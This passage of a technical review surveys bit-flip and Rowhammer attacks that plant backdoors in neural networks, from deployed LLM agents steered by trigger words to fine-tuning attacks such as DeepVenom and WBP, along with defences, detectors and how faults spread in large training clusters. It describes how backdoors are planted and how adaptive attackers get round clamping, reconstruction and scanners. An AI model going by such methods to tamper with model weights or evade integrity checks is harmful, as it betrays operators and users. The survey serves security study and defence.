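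This is only a narrow form of backdoor, because each attack targets a particular question. The side effects are hard to judge because *TFL* gives no scores from before the attack. Afterwards, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B scored 81% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 48% on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. *TFL* also describes a Rowhammer set-up with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, on which the team found about 5.5 million weak cells. But it doesn't report separate results for models altered by hammering, so its success figures are not evidence that the attack works on real memory.

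Guo and colleagues also describe attacks between these two extremes. PrisonBreak removes a model's safety restrictions with fewer than 25 bit flips, so that the model produces harmful content. SilentStriker makes a model give wrong but fluent answers, which users are less likely to recognise as a fault than gibberish. Neither attack lets the attacker control a specific answer.

The closest match to a conventional backdoor comes from work on agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks in stages and uses outside tools. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered models of 3 to 13 billion parameters with up to 50 flips. In one example, the word "sneakers" in a shopper's request makes the agent recommend Adidas. The trigger can also be a word that appears at a later stage, such as a brand in a list of search results. In a third version,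 the trigger makes the agent use the attacker's preferred tool or online shop.

| Attack on the agent | Attack success rate | Outputs left unchanged when they should be |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the user's request | 93–99% | 90–100% |
| Trigger in text from a later stage | 22–94% | 75–95% |
| Choice of tool or service | 67–100% | 90–98% |

The ranges cover six models for each attack. Triggers in later stages work less well because the text there is much longer, in one case more than seven times as long as the user's request, so a single word has less influence. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can flip any chosen bit, and they report no hammering. For language models, the evidence shows that changing small sets of bits can produce a backdoor, but not that an attacker could flip those sets in a real memory chip. The experience with image classifiers is a reason not to assume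 that this is possible. The models are also much smaller than Meta's largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters.

### Known weights on a shared machine

These attacks share two demanding assumptions. In Tol and colleagues' scenario, the attacker knows the model's structure and every weight, and runs an unprivileged program on a machine that has the model in its physical memory. The attacker needs a few test images but not the training data.

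It is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the weights of a public model that a company has deployed unchanged, but not those of a private model. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, relaxes this assumption by considering services that combine a public encoder, which extracts features from an image, with a private decoder, which turns them into a label. The attacker knows only the encoder and learns about the rest by sending queries. On DDR4 memory, an average of 48 flips gave a success rate of 89.9% and reduced accuracy by 3.1%. The attacker still had to be on the same machine and share the memory that held the encoder.

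The weights also have to stay fixed between the calculation and the hammering, which is true of deployed models but not of models in training. A cell that flips only from 0 to 1 is useless if its bit has become a 1, and a flip that worked on one version of a model may do nothing to the next.

Tol and colleagues, *ROBBIN* and *Tossing in the Dark* flipped bits in ordinary computer memory, whereas large language models mostly run on accelerators. The page-table attacks on GDDR6 cards could in principle remove the problem of unintended flips, because they would let attackers write exactly the changes they had calculated.

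### Why reloading the model removes the backdoor

A deployed model normally exists both as a file on disk and as a copy in memory. When a program changes a file's contents in the usual way, the operating system marks the affected page in memory as modified and later writes it back to disk. A Rowhammer flip changes memory without a write command, so the operating system has no record of the change and the file on disk stays the same.

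The backdoor lasts as long as the altered copy remains in memory. Restarting the program may not remove it, because operating systems keep recently used files in memory. Tol and colleagues explain that a program that reopens the file can receive the same corrupted copy. The backdoor disappears once the system discards that copy and reads the file from disk again.

This makes the tampering hard to investigate, because an auditor who loads the model from disk will examine a clean copy. *ROBBIN* points out that well-known backdoor detectors, such as Neural Cleanse, would find nothing in that copy. The attacker also gains less, because any routine reload removes the changes and the attack has to begin again.

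Training is different in this respect, since a checkpoint can carry a flipped master weight through a restart.

### Defences and how well they held

Several defences make the weights harder to exploit. Tol and colleagues tested three of them on a ResNet-32 classifier:

- Binary weights, which take only two values, shrank the model to 65 pages. With at most one flip per page, the attack could not make enough changes to plant a backdoor. The cost was lower accuracy.
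- Weight clustering pushes the weights towards two values during training. It cut attack success to 43% when the attacker tried to preserve clean accuracy. An attacker who didn't mind reducing that accuracy to 9.9% could still reach 98%, so the method protects against a hidden backdoor but not against sabotage.
- Weight reconstruction spreads the effect of a changed weight over others. Attack success fell from 91% to 33%, but returned to 94% when the attacker knew about the defence and planned for it.

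*ROBBIN* instead proposes that the operator map the memory pages with weak cells and never store weights in them. On the module where the researchers tried this, clean accuracy returned to 91%, and attack success fell to the 62% and 49% that the trigger achieves without any bit flips. However, the method needs a complete map, and on the three modules it would have made between 7% and 61% of the pages unavailable for weights.

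Protecting only the most important bits or layers helps much less. When Wang and colleagues made the 100 most critical bits of each agent's model impossible to flip, the attack flipped other bits and still succeeded more than 90% of the time. When Guo and colleagues excluded the last layer of Qwen3-8B from their attack, the number of flips needed rose from 3 to 17 with 8-bit weights, but only from 4 to 5 with bfloat16.

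Repeating a calculation doesn't help either if both runs use the same corrupted weights. DeepDyve compares the main model's answer with a smaller model's and reruns the main model when they disagree, so it relies on the fault being gone by the second run. A Rowhammer flip stays in memory, so the second answer is wrong too.

Checksums are a more direct defence. A method called RADAR stores a short summary of the most significant bits in each group of weights and checks it whenever the model runs. Tol and colleagues estimated that covering every bit of ResNet-20 would add up to 40% to the running time. Checking less often would reduce this overhead but could leave a backdoor in place between checks. Since a deployed model's weights should never change, any difference from the original file is evidence of a fault or an attack. During training, the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed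 original to compare them with.

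## Experiments that flip bits while a model is being trained

A backdoor added during training can become permanent, because the altered weights are saved in the checkpoints and the finished model. Few researchers have tried to add one through hardware faults. They worked with image classifiers, mostly during fine-tuning, in which a user briefly trains an existing model for a new task.

### Why a changing model is a harder target

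During training, the weights keep changing and an outsider usually can't see them. A planned flip may no longer be possible because the bit has already changed. Even if the flip succeeds, it may not have the intended effect, because the surrounding weights differ from the ones the attacker used to plan it. Later updates can also weaken any effect it has.

*DeepVenom*, a 2024 paper by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, tested whether two attacks designed for finished models, TBT and ProFlip, still work when the flips are calculated on a different copy of the model. The team calculated the flips on their own partly trained copy, where both attacks succeeded on more than 93% of triggered images. They then tried the same flips on a victim's model that had started from the same public weights but was trained separately. Only 51 to 60% of the flips were still possible. On a vision transformer, the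 two attacks succeeded on 2.2% and 1.4% of triggered images. On the classifier ResNet18 they reached 48% and 58%, but the triggers alone achieved 51% and 45%, so the flips contributed little. The team made the flips at the end of the victim's training, so later updates can't have caused the failure.

Fine-tuning changes some bits of a model's weights much more often than others. When Cai and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, each mantissa bit had about an even chance of having changed. Some exponent bits almost never changed, because fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly. An attacker can target these stable bits, but only if they know the weights from which training started.

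In another test, the team made a single round of flips designed for a model in training. The backdoor worked very well at first, but later updates weakened it. By the end of fine-tuning, its success rate had fallen to 51.5% on the classifier VGG16 and 36.5% on ResNet50. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses what it learned for one task while it trains on another.

### Flips in the working copy and in the master weights

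In a run with two copies of the weights, the effect of a flip depends on which copy it hits. Suppose a flip changes a weight in the low-precision working copy from 0.01 to 0.16 just before the forward pass. The accelerators use 0.16 for that step's calculations, but the optimizer applies its update to the master copy, where the weight is still 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the master weight typically ends the step between 0.0097 and 0.0103, and the system makes the next working copy from that value.

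The displacement of 0.15 therefore lasts only one step, but the wrong gradients may leave small changes in this weight, in other weights and in the optimizer's running averages. To cause a large lasting effect, the attacker would have to repeat the flip many times so that those changes add up.

If the flip hits the master weight instead, the next working copy also contains 0.16 and the error persists. This makes the master weights the better target, although in a sharded run each accelerator holds only a slice of them.

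The nearest experimental evidence comes from *DeepVenom*, in which the victims used PyTorch and trained with 32-bit weights. PyTorch keeps one array of weights per layer throughout the run and calculates the updates in temporary memory. Flips in the weight arrays lasted, but flips in the temporary memory had no lasting effect because PyTorch resets it at the start of every step. The temporary memory differs slightly from a working copy, but the system overwrites both.

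### How long a flipped master weight lasts

AdamW changes each master weight *w* according to this rule:

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* / (√*v* + ε) − η · λ · *w*

Here η is the learning rate, *m* is AdamW's running average of the gradients, and *v* is its running average of their squares. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero with strength λ.

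If the gradients keep roughly the same sign and size, *m*/√*v* is close to 1 and the weight moves by about η at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, reversing a displacement of 0.15 takes

0.15 / 0.0003 = 500 steps.

This is only a rough guide. A sudden large gradient can make the steps bigger for a while, and gradients that keep changing sign make them smaller.

The estimate also assumes that the gradients push the weight back, which they do only if the displacement makes the model's predictions worse. A successful backdoor barely affects ordinary inputs, so training on clean data may give little reason to reverse the flip. Weight decay would still act. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.00003 at each step, and halving the weight takes

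ln 2 / 0.00003 ≈ 23,000 steps.

Both times grow as the learning rate falls. The second and third rows of this table use the peak and planned final rates of Meta's largest Llama 3 run, with the same λ of 0.1 for comparison:

| Learning rate | Steps for gradients to reverse a displacement of 0.15 | Steps for weight decay alone to halve the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 500 | 23,000 |
| 0.00008 | 1,900 | 87,000 |
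| 0.0000008 | 190,000 | 8.7 million |

Meta's schedule covered 1.2 million steps. A flip near the end of such a run could remain in the finished model almost unchanged.

However, a weight can stay displaced after the backdoor has stopped working. In the single-round test on VGG16 and ResNet50, training continued for roughly 2,000 steps after the flips. At that experiment's learning rate of 0.00002, Adam (the same optimizer without this form of weight decay) would normally move a weight by no more than about 0.04 over those steps, so most of a 0.15 displacement would have remained. The flips in the experiment may have displaced weights by less than that, but the result suggests that the backdoor faded partly because other weights changed.

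### Faults in intermediate results

Two early studies altered activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, rather than weights. The model calculates new activations for every batch, so a fault in them can have a lasting effect only through the gradients.

Cai, Zhang and Yao, in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (2022), simulated bit flips in memory during the fine-tuning of five image classifiers. In each batch of 64 images, they took one image with the attacker's target label and flipped bits in its activations at one layer. The model learned to associate the resulting pattern with the target label. This resembles data poisoning, except that the training images are not altered. After training, the team queried the model to find a patch of pixels that produced the same response.

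On average, the backdoor succeeded on 99.98% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.60 percentage points. On VGG16, a patch found the same way on an untampered model succeeded less than 25% of the time, so the faults accounted for most of the attack's success.

The attack would be very hard to carry out with real memory. It flips one bit in each channel (one of the parallel grids of numbers in a layer's output), and VGG16 had 64 channels at the attacked layer. This comes to about 500,000 flips over ten passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Attacking only a tenth of the batches still worked, but would require about 50,000 flips. The attacker must also know when an image with the right label is being processed and where its activations are stored. Cai and colleagues did not hammer any memory during training, but they modelled one limit of real memory by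 varying the position of the flips within memory pages, which made almost no difference to the success rate.

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) studied a different fault, in which the processor skips an instruction. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to their activations, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Skipping an instruction can make ReLU output zero whatever the input. The team simulated this in chosen neurons for half of the training images in a target class, and the network learned to associate zeros from those neurons with that class.

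The attacker then looks for an image *x* that makes those neurons output zero without any fault. For each neuron, the image has to satisfy

*w* · *x* + *b* ≤ 0,

where *w* holds the neuron's weights and *b* is a constant that the network also learns. Ordinary software can solve these conditions together, and the image can still resemble an icon or a different handwritten digit. There is no fixed trigger to add to other pictures, so this differs from a conventional backdoor.

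The main network in *FooBaR* was tiny, with 128 neurons in its first hidden layer, and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With faults in 25 or more of those neurons, 60 to 100% of the constructed images fooled it. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 96.9 and 98%, compared with about 97.3% without an attack. In a small convolutional network, 8 of the 12 constructed images worked when the team faulted 20% of the ReLUs, and all 12 worked at 40%. At 60% or more, the conditions had no solution.

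*FooBaR* is important here because it trains its networks from random initial weights rather than from a public model. But the attacker can see the training images as they arrive and later learns the relevant weights. Breier and colleagues acknowledge that further training without faults would remove the attacker's advantage.

*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of fault to larger classifiers during fine-tuning. Its best success rates were 98.30% on VGG-19, 97.94% on ResNet-50 and 88.94% on DenseNet-121. When the team retrained the models on the manipulated images, success fell to roughly 5%. The attack assumes that the attacker can access the model's weights and code and cause the fault at the right moment. Earlier laser experiments had shown that the fault is possible in a laboratory, but not that an attacker could cause it on demand in a training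 cluster.

### Flipping weights in real memory

*DeepVenom* is the most complete demonstration of using hardware faults to add a backdoor during training, because it flipped bits in real memory while a victim's model was training. The victim downloads a clean public model, replaces its last layer and fine-tunes the whole network on clean data. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine, knows the public model and the new task, and has 5% of the victim's data.

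The attacker first fine-tunes five local copies of the public model, each with a different random last layer. The attacker then focuses on the neurons just before that layer that respond most strongly to the target class. Because all the models share the same starting point, these neurons are likely to have a similar role in the victim's model. The attacker chooses a trigger and a set of bit flips that activate these neurons in all five copies.

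To counter forgetting, the attacker tests the local copies every 100 steps and plans more flips whenever success falls below 97%. The first round needed the most flips, and later rounds usually needed one or two. The attacker then repeats this schedule on the victim's model.

Cai and colleagues carried out the attack on desktop computers with Intel processors, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4. The victims trained on the CPU. More than 99% of the attempted flips succeeded when the hammering lasted long enough. Each row below gives the average of ten runs:

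| Model and new task | Flips | Success with trigger alone | Success with trigger and flips | Clean accuracy, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8%, 99.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3%, 80.2% |
| ResNet18, house numbers | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4%, 98.3% |
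| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 photographs | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8%, 85.5% |

The average success rate was 97.8%, with 11 to 49 flips over the whole attack. The vision transformer gives the clearest evidence, because its trigger does almost nothing without the flips and covers only about 0.5% of the image, compared with nearly 10% for the other models.

The attack depends heavily on access to some of the victim's data. With 3% of the data, it still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the two models in this test. With 1%, success fell to 47.8% on ResNet18 and to 40.2% on the vision transformer, where results varied greatly between runs. The ResNet18 figure is close to what the trigger alone achieved in the main test, so the bit flips may have added very little.

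The victim's training settings also matter. The attacker planned the flips using the Adam optimizer. Some victims instead used stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer whose steps depend directly on the size of the gradient. At the higher of two learning rates, this reduced success on the house-number task to 58.0%, compared with 53.5% for the trigger alone in the main test. Success rates for the other four models at this setting were 82 to 98%. The team suggests that the house-number attack was fragile because it finished after only three rounds, which left a long time for the backdoor to fade.

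Once the full series of flips was complete, the backdoor was much more durable. The researchers trained ResNet18 for ten more passes through its data and the vision transformer for one more, adding half the original training time in each case. The backdoor's success rate fell by only 1.3%. The attack's exact timing also mattered little on VGG16, where starting at any point in the first 90% of fine-tuning changed the final success rate by less than 2%.

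The evidence for GPUs is weaker. The team fine-tuned two models on an NVIDIA A40 and changed the selected bits in software. The results differed by less than 1.4% from those on CPUs, which suggests that the flips would work if an attacker could make them. Rowhammer on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory has since become practical, but nobody appears to have combined it with this attack.

The reviewers who accepted *DeepVenom* for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised similar concerns. They noted that an attacker might struggle to share the victim's machine, obtain part of the dataset and track training, and that the experiments covered only fine-tuning on CPUs.

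### An attack that does not need to know the task

*WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight bit poisoning", removed the need to know what the victim is training the model to do. The attacker needs only the public starting model and 256 images from the dataset that model was originally trained on. In exchange, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the victim's model gives when it sees the trigger.

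An earlier method retrained a public model so that triggered images produced a preset pattern in the layer before the classifier. The team tried to do the same with bit flips, but after 500 flips in VGG16 and normal fine-tuning, the backdoor succeeded on only 1.8% of triggered images. WBP instead pushes the pattern for triggered images as far as possible from the patterns for clean ones, in whatever direction takes the fewest flips.

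The 1.8% figure makes the improvement look larger than it was. In a later comparison, the team also optimised the trigger for the earlier method, and that method then averaged 23.4% across four models and several training settings. It still used 500 flips per model, while WBP reached 98.0% with an average of about 26 flips.

In the main tests, WBP attacked six models on four tasks each. The version with the fewest flips averaged a 99.3% success rate with 26.2 flips, and ResNet18 needed 11. The team flipped one bit every 50 steps during a 5,000-step fine-tuning run. The paper describes how to flip the bits in DDR4 memory but gives no separate success rates for models attacked that way, so *DeepVenom* remains the better evidence that the whole process works on hardware.

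These backdoors lasted without further flips. When the researchers extended the fine-tuning of four models to 50,000 steps, the average success rate was still 97.5%. Converting one model's weights to 8-bit integers after training reduced the success rate by less than 0.1%. The difference from the single-round *DeepVenom* test may come partly from the looser goal in *WBP*, which counts any wrong answer as a success.

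### Weight-range clamping and other defences

A bit flip can push a weight outside the normal range for its layer. Weight-range clamping detects such a value and replaces it with the largest or smallest weight the layer had in the original public model.

Cai and colleagues tested clamping against *DeepVenom* on two models, and average attack success fell to 39.7%. On VGG16 it was 17.7%, almost the same as with the trigger alone, so clamping removed nearly all the effect of the flips. On ResNet18 it was 61.7%, still above the 46.6% with the trigger alone.

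The researchers then assumed that the attacker knew about the defence and planned flips that would work within the allowed range. The attack's success rate returned to about 92% on both models, but VGG16 now needed 52 flips instead of 19, and ResNet18 needed 46 instead of 15. Clamping therefore roughly tripled the number of flips needed but did not prevent the attack. Clamping would also be harder to use when training from scratch, because there is no finished public model from which to take the normal ranges.

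*WBP* examined a stronger defense, which locks the 1,000 most important weights against tampering. The attack's success rate fell to 3.9% on ResNet18 and 1.8% on DenseNet121. On VGG16 and EfficientNet, it fell by only about 30%. The operator also has to know which weights matter most, and that may change during a long training run.

Scanning the finished model for backdoors was unreliable. One detector, Neural Cleanse, detected only 7.1% of the backdoored VGG16 models. Another, K-Arm, flagged three of the four models it was tested on but did not correctly identify what the backdoor did.

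The master weights should not change between optimizer updates. An operator could store a checksum after each update and verify it before the next, which would catch even flips that leave a weight within its normal range. Neither team tested this. The check would add time to every step, and an intruder who controls the machine might be able to disable it.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

*DeepVenom* and *WBP* are weak evidence about attacks on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from scratch. In both attacks, the attacker and the victim start from the same public weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights so little that the attacker can predict many of the bits in the victim's memory.

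A pretraining run usually starts from random weights that an outsider doesn't know. Rehearsing the attack with the same data and model design may not help, because two runs can learn similar features but place them in different neurons. This is possible because, as Breier and colleagues point out, rearranging the neurons in a fully connected layer, together with their connections, gives exactly the same mathematical model. A flip planned for one run could therefore hit an unrelated feature in the other.

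*FooBaR* avoids this problem by altering activations during training, so the attacker doesn't need to know the initial weights. But the attacker has to cause the faults while the network is processing images of one class. Text for training a language model rarely has such labels, so the attacker would need another way to time the faults. Many language models also use activation functions other than ReLU, which would make the attacker's conditions harder to solve.

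An intruder who stole a recent checkpoint would have a much better starting point. Late in pretraining, the learning rate is low and many weights change slowly, much as they do in fine-tuning. The intruder could train a local copy from the checkpoint and look for stable bits, but would need access to the data and enough hardware to run the model. Nobody has shown that the planned flips would still transfer from the copy to the real model at that scale. VGG16, the largest victim in these experiments, has 138 million parameters, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model has about 3,000 times as many.

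The existing experiments apply more directly to organisations that fine-tune public models on shared machines, because an attacker can know the starting weights. However, the published demonstrations cover image classifiers, not language models.

### Recent work on language models and other systems

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor by flipping bits while a language model trains, or during the pretraining of any large model. Most recent attacks still alter finished models. *FlipVLA* (2026), which involves no training by the victim, adds backdoors to two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The backdoors succeeded in 90.22 to 100% of triggered cases and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by at most 1.5 percentage points.

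*DeepVenom* suggested, without testing it, that its training attack could work on computers in which the CPU and an integrated GPU share the same memory. *BridgeHammer* (2026) examines such computers, but it addresses backdoors in deployed models, so it does not show whether the training attack would work on them.

In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025) proposes manipulating what the devices' sensors observe, so that their updates make the server access the same areas of memory repeatedly. In tests with speech recognition and CIFAR-10, about 70% of updates were repeated, which is enough to cause bit flips in the server's memory, according to the paper. The attacker doesn't need to run a program on the server, but the attack only corrupts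 memory and doesn't produce a chosen behaviour in the model.

The experiments closest to language-model pretraining inject random or systematic faults to study reliability. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into the calculations of a 60-million-parameter language model during 1,000 training steps. Only ten of the 32 bit positions tested had a measurable effect, and all ten were in exponents. Four increased the model's loss, and the other six produced NaN values, which an operator would easily notice. *TrainSDC* injected faults throughout the main components of language models, in both the forward and backward passes, to understand and repair accidental errors.

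## How parallel training spreads or erases a corrupted value

Accelerators in a large training run constantly exchange results. An error on one of them may shrink to almost nothing in an average or reach every copy of the model at full size, depending mainly on which number is wrong.

### A cluster of 16,384 accelerators

The examples below use a layout from Meta that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists for training with sequences of 8,192 tokens. It combines 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, which uses 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. These GPUs hold 128 copies of the model, called replicas, each split across 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs.

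If each tensor-parallel group sits inside one eight-GPU server, where the connections are fastest, a server handles one pipeline stage of one replica, or about eight of the model's 126 layers. Each GPU stores a working copy of about 3.2 billion weights, and one GPU in each of the other 127 replicas stores the same weights. These 128 GPUs divide the master weights and optimizer state among themselves.

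One training step then has four parts:

1. Each replica calculates gradients from its own 16 sequences. The whole cluster processes 2,048 sequences per step.
2. The GPUs that share the same weights add up their gradients. Each receives the result for its own slice, an operation called reduce-scatter.
3. Each GPU updates its slice of the master weights.
4. Each GPU sends the new values to the other replicas, so that all of them have a complete working copy. This is called all-gather.

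*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, a 2025 paper by Chu, Xie and colleagues at Meta, reports that the replicas exchange gradients and weights only once per step, while the GPUs in a tensor-parallel group exchange results four times in every layer.

Newer runs divide their GPUs differently. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 73 days of training on 1,024 and later 1,536 H200 GPUs, with 16-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way expert parallelism. The H200s had enough memory that the run didn't need tensor parallelism. With 1,536 GPUs, each pipeline stage had 1,536 / 16 = 96 data-parallel workers. The run also divided the optimizer state among these workers, so the main conclusions below still apply, with 96 in place of 128.

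### A wrong gradient in one replica

If *g*ᵢ is the gradient that replica *i* calculates for a weight, the optimizer receives the average:

ḡ = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₂₈) / 128

An error of δ in one replica therefore changes the average by δ/128. If the correct gradient is 0.001 in every replica and a fault changes one of them to 0.129, the average only doubles to 0.002, although the error is 128 times the correct value. Reversing the sign of one replica's gradient would lower the average by 1.6%. The worst gradient error that Ma and colleagues measured on a faulty server was 5.1%, which averaging would reduce to 0.04% of one replica's gradient.

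Averaging gives much less protection against a corrupted value once the GPUs have started adding up the gradients. With 128 replicas, a flip that doubles one replica's gradient raises the average by 1/128, but the same flip in the finished sum doubles the average. Partial sums pass through the network cards, so a compromised card could corrupt the gradients at this more vulnerable stage.

In both cases, every replica receives the same wrong average and makes the same wrong update. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes this problem in large training runs at the AI company Adept. The replicas still match one another, so the only way to find the error is to repeat the calculation.

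Averaging also fails against extremely large values, so one replica can spoil the average for all 128. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.01 multiplies it by 2^128, and averaging divides the result by only 128, or 2^7. NaN is worse, because any sum that includes NaN is itself NaN.

### What gradient clipping and Adam change

Training programs usually limit the size of each update with gradient clipping. The program calculates the norm of the whole gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared values). If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the program multiplies every value in the gradient by τ divided by the norm.

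Suppose the clipping threshold is 1 and the correct gradient has a norm of 0.5. A fault in one replica changes the average gradient of a single weight by 1,000. The norm rises to about 1,000, so clipping divides every weight's gradient by about 1,000. This reduces the corrupted gradient to about 1, but it also reduces the combined norm of the correct gradients to about 0.0005. Clipping limits the size of the error, but the step loses almost all its useful information.

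An even larger error can have a milder effect on the weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, squaring any number above about 1.8 × 10^19 gives infinity, so one such gradient can make the norm infinite. Clipping then multiplies the gradients by the threshold divided by infinity, which is zero, so every finite gradient becomes zero. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports this result from fault injection on a single GPU, where the optimizer then moved the weights using only its running average of past gradients. The paper notes that in a data-parallel run, one faulty replica could waste a step's work on thousands of devices.

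Gradient clipping cannot repair a gradient that is already NaN or infinite. A single NaN makes the norm NaN, and clipping then multiplies every gradient in the model by a factor computed from that norm, so they all become NaN. Unless the system checks for this and skips the update, all the weights become NaN too, and the run has to return to a checkpoint.

Adam limits the damage further because it divides its running average of gradients, *m*, by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, *v*. At each step, typical settings keep 90% of the old *m* and 99.9% of the old *v*. A single enormous gradient *G* therefore adds 0.1*G* to *m* and 0.001*G*² to *v*. The resulting update is about

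η × 0.1*G* / √(0.001*G*²) ≈ 3.2η,

where η is the learning rate. The size of *G* cancels out. As *m* returns to normal over the following steps, the weight moves by a total of about 32η. At Meta's peak learning rate of 0.00008, that is about 0.0025. If Adam kept only 95% of the old *v*, the total would be about 6η.

Flipping one bit of a master weight can move it from 0.01 to 0.16 at once, a change about 60 times as large as the one a single wrong gradient causes. One wrong gradient is therefore a poor way to set a weight to a chosen value. Repeated errors could do more, since *m* accumulates them.

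*v* stays large after the movement it limits has ended. In the clipping example, a typical gradient in a model with 405 billion weights is about 0.5 / √(405 × 10^9), or 8 × 10^−7, so the corrupted one is over a million times too large. With the 99.9% setting, *v* would need about 21,000 steps to fall back near its usual level, and the weight would barely move for most of that time. One nearly frozen weight is harmless, but a fault that affects many gradients could slow learning noticeably. Without clipping, *v* can become infinite and stop updates to the affected weights completely, as happened in one of the fault-injection runs.

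Clipping does not remove all the harm. The longer experiments in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* trained models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters with clipping on, and each injected fault set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps. In tests on real faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* found that the effect depended strongly on how stable training was. The same error may therefore do more damage at one point in a run than at another.

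### A wrong activation

In a tensor-parallel group, each of the eight GPUs calculates a partial result for a layer's activations. The group adds these results together without dividing by eight, so an error in one of them isn't reduced by averaging. Other GPUs then use the incorrect sum in their next calculation. Ma and colleagues had to compare results before this exchange, because otherwise an error on one GPU would have spread to the others and made its source hard to identify.

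The server then sends its activations to the next pipeline stage, again without diluting the error. In Meta's system, each server held several groups of layers from different parts of the model, so the data passed through the same 16 servers more than once, and an error could return to an earlier server in the sequence. During the backward pass, gradients travel through all the layers in reverse. By the end of the step, the error can affect the gradients on all 128 GPUs of the replica.

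A fault that occurs once in the forward pass affects one token and possibly later tokens in the same sequence. The other 2,047 sequences in the step are unaffected, and the final gradient is an average over all 2,048. After the step, only the resulting small change in the weights and optimizer state remains.

Meta (2025) notes in an account of its AI hardware that silent corruption can occur in both the forward and backward passes. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption*, faults in the backward pass were much more harmful. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused a brief jump in the loss, but faults in the backward pass caused nearly all the lasting increases in loss and every spike in the gradient norm. These tests used one GPU, and Ma and colleagues used tensor parallelism within one server, so any account of how an error spreads through the whole cluster is inferred from the way the system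 exchanges data.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the sub-networks, or experts, for each token and chooses those with the highest scores. A tiny error in a score can therefore have a large effect on how the model processes a token. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order and send the token through different weights.

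Expert parallelism also sends tokens to other GPUs, which gives an error another way to spread. Systems commonly form expert groups from GPUs that would otherwise work on separate data. If the A.X K1 run did this, its 96 data-parallel workers held only 96 / 8 = 12 copies of each expert. An error in one copy's gradient would then be diluted about 12-fold rather than 96-fold.

A corrupted weight inside an expert affects only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. This could help a backdoor go unnoticed on ordinary inputs, but the backdoor would also fail on any input that contains the trigger and goes to a different expert.

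Routing tokens to experts requires a lot of counting and indexing, and errors in those calculations often cause crashes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which a faulty GPU corrupted the assignment of tokens to experts. The number of tokens no longer matched the memory set aside for them, and the program stopped. In another case, a wrong remainder in a token's index calculation made the program read outside a table. Both errors looked like software bugs because the code failed some time after the fault.

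### A wrong weight in one replica

In the simplest form of data parallelism, every replica keeps a full copy of the master weights and optimizer state, and the copies stay identical because every replica applies the same updates. If a fault changes a weight from 0.01 to 0.16 in one of 128 replicas, later updates change that weight by the same amount in every replica, so the difference persists, shrinking only slowly through weight decay. The fault affects the other replicas only through the faulty replica's share of the average gradient.

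This kind of error is easy to detect. Elsen and his co-authors had each machine regularly calculate a checksum of all its weights and optimizer state. The machines then compared checksums, which required sending only a few bytes. If one machine's checksum differed from the others, its weights or optimizer state must have changed.

Once, about a third of the machines had one checksum and the rest had another. Independent faults could not plausibly have produced identical errors on so many machines. Elsen and colleagues traced the pattern to the way machines share the summed gradients. The machines pass each finished part of the sum around a ring, and each one copies what it receives before sending it on. If a value changes along the way, all the later machines copy the wrong version.

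The checksums could not show which group was right. If the corruption happens early in the ring, most machines have the wrong value, so a majority vote would choose the wrong weights.

### A wrong master weight in a sharded run

The 16,384-GPU layout has no spare copies of the master weights to compare. If a fault changes a master weight from 0.01 to 0.16, the GPU that holds it sends the new value to the other replicas at the next all-gather. All 128 working copies then contain 0.16, so comparing them shows no difference, and every replica calculates its gradients with the wrong weight.

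Sharding therefore limits an intruder who controls one server to directly changing about 0.05% of the master weights. However, the system copies those changes to the whole cluster without diluting them, so the intruder doesn't need access to the other replicas.

Comparing working copies would still reveal some errors. If a value changes during the all-gather, or in one GPU's memory afterwards, that replica differs from the others for the rest of the step. The next all-gather overwrites the changed value, so the check has to happen before then. Chu and colleagues explain that each replica in Meta's arrangement kept a complete working copy, which makes this check possible. With full sharding, GPUs also divide the working copy, and Elsen and colleagues conclude that the comparison they use is then impossible.

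To detect a changed master weight, the operator needs to check the slice itself. A checksum would catch a change that happens between updates, but it would miss a mistake made during an update, because the system would calculate the checksum from the wrong result.

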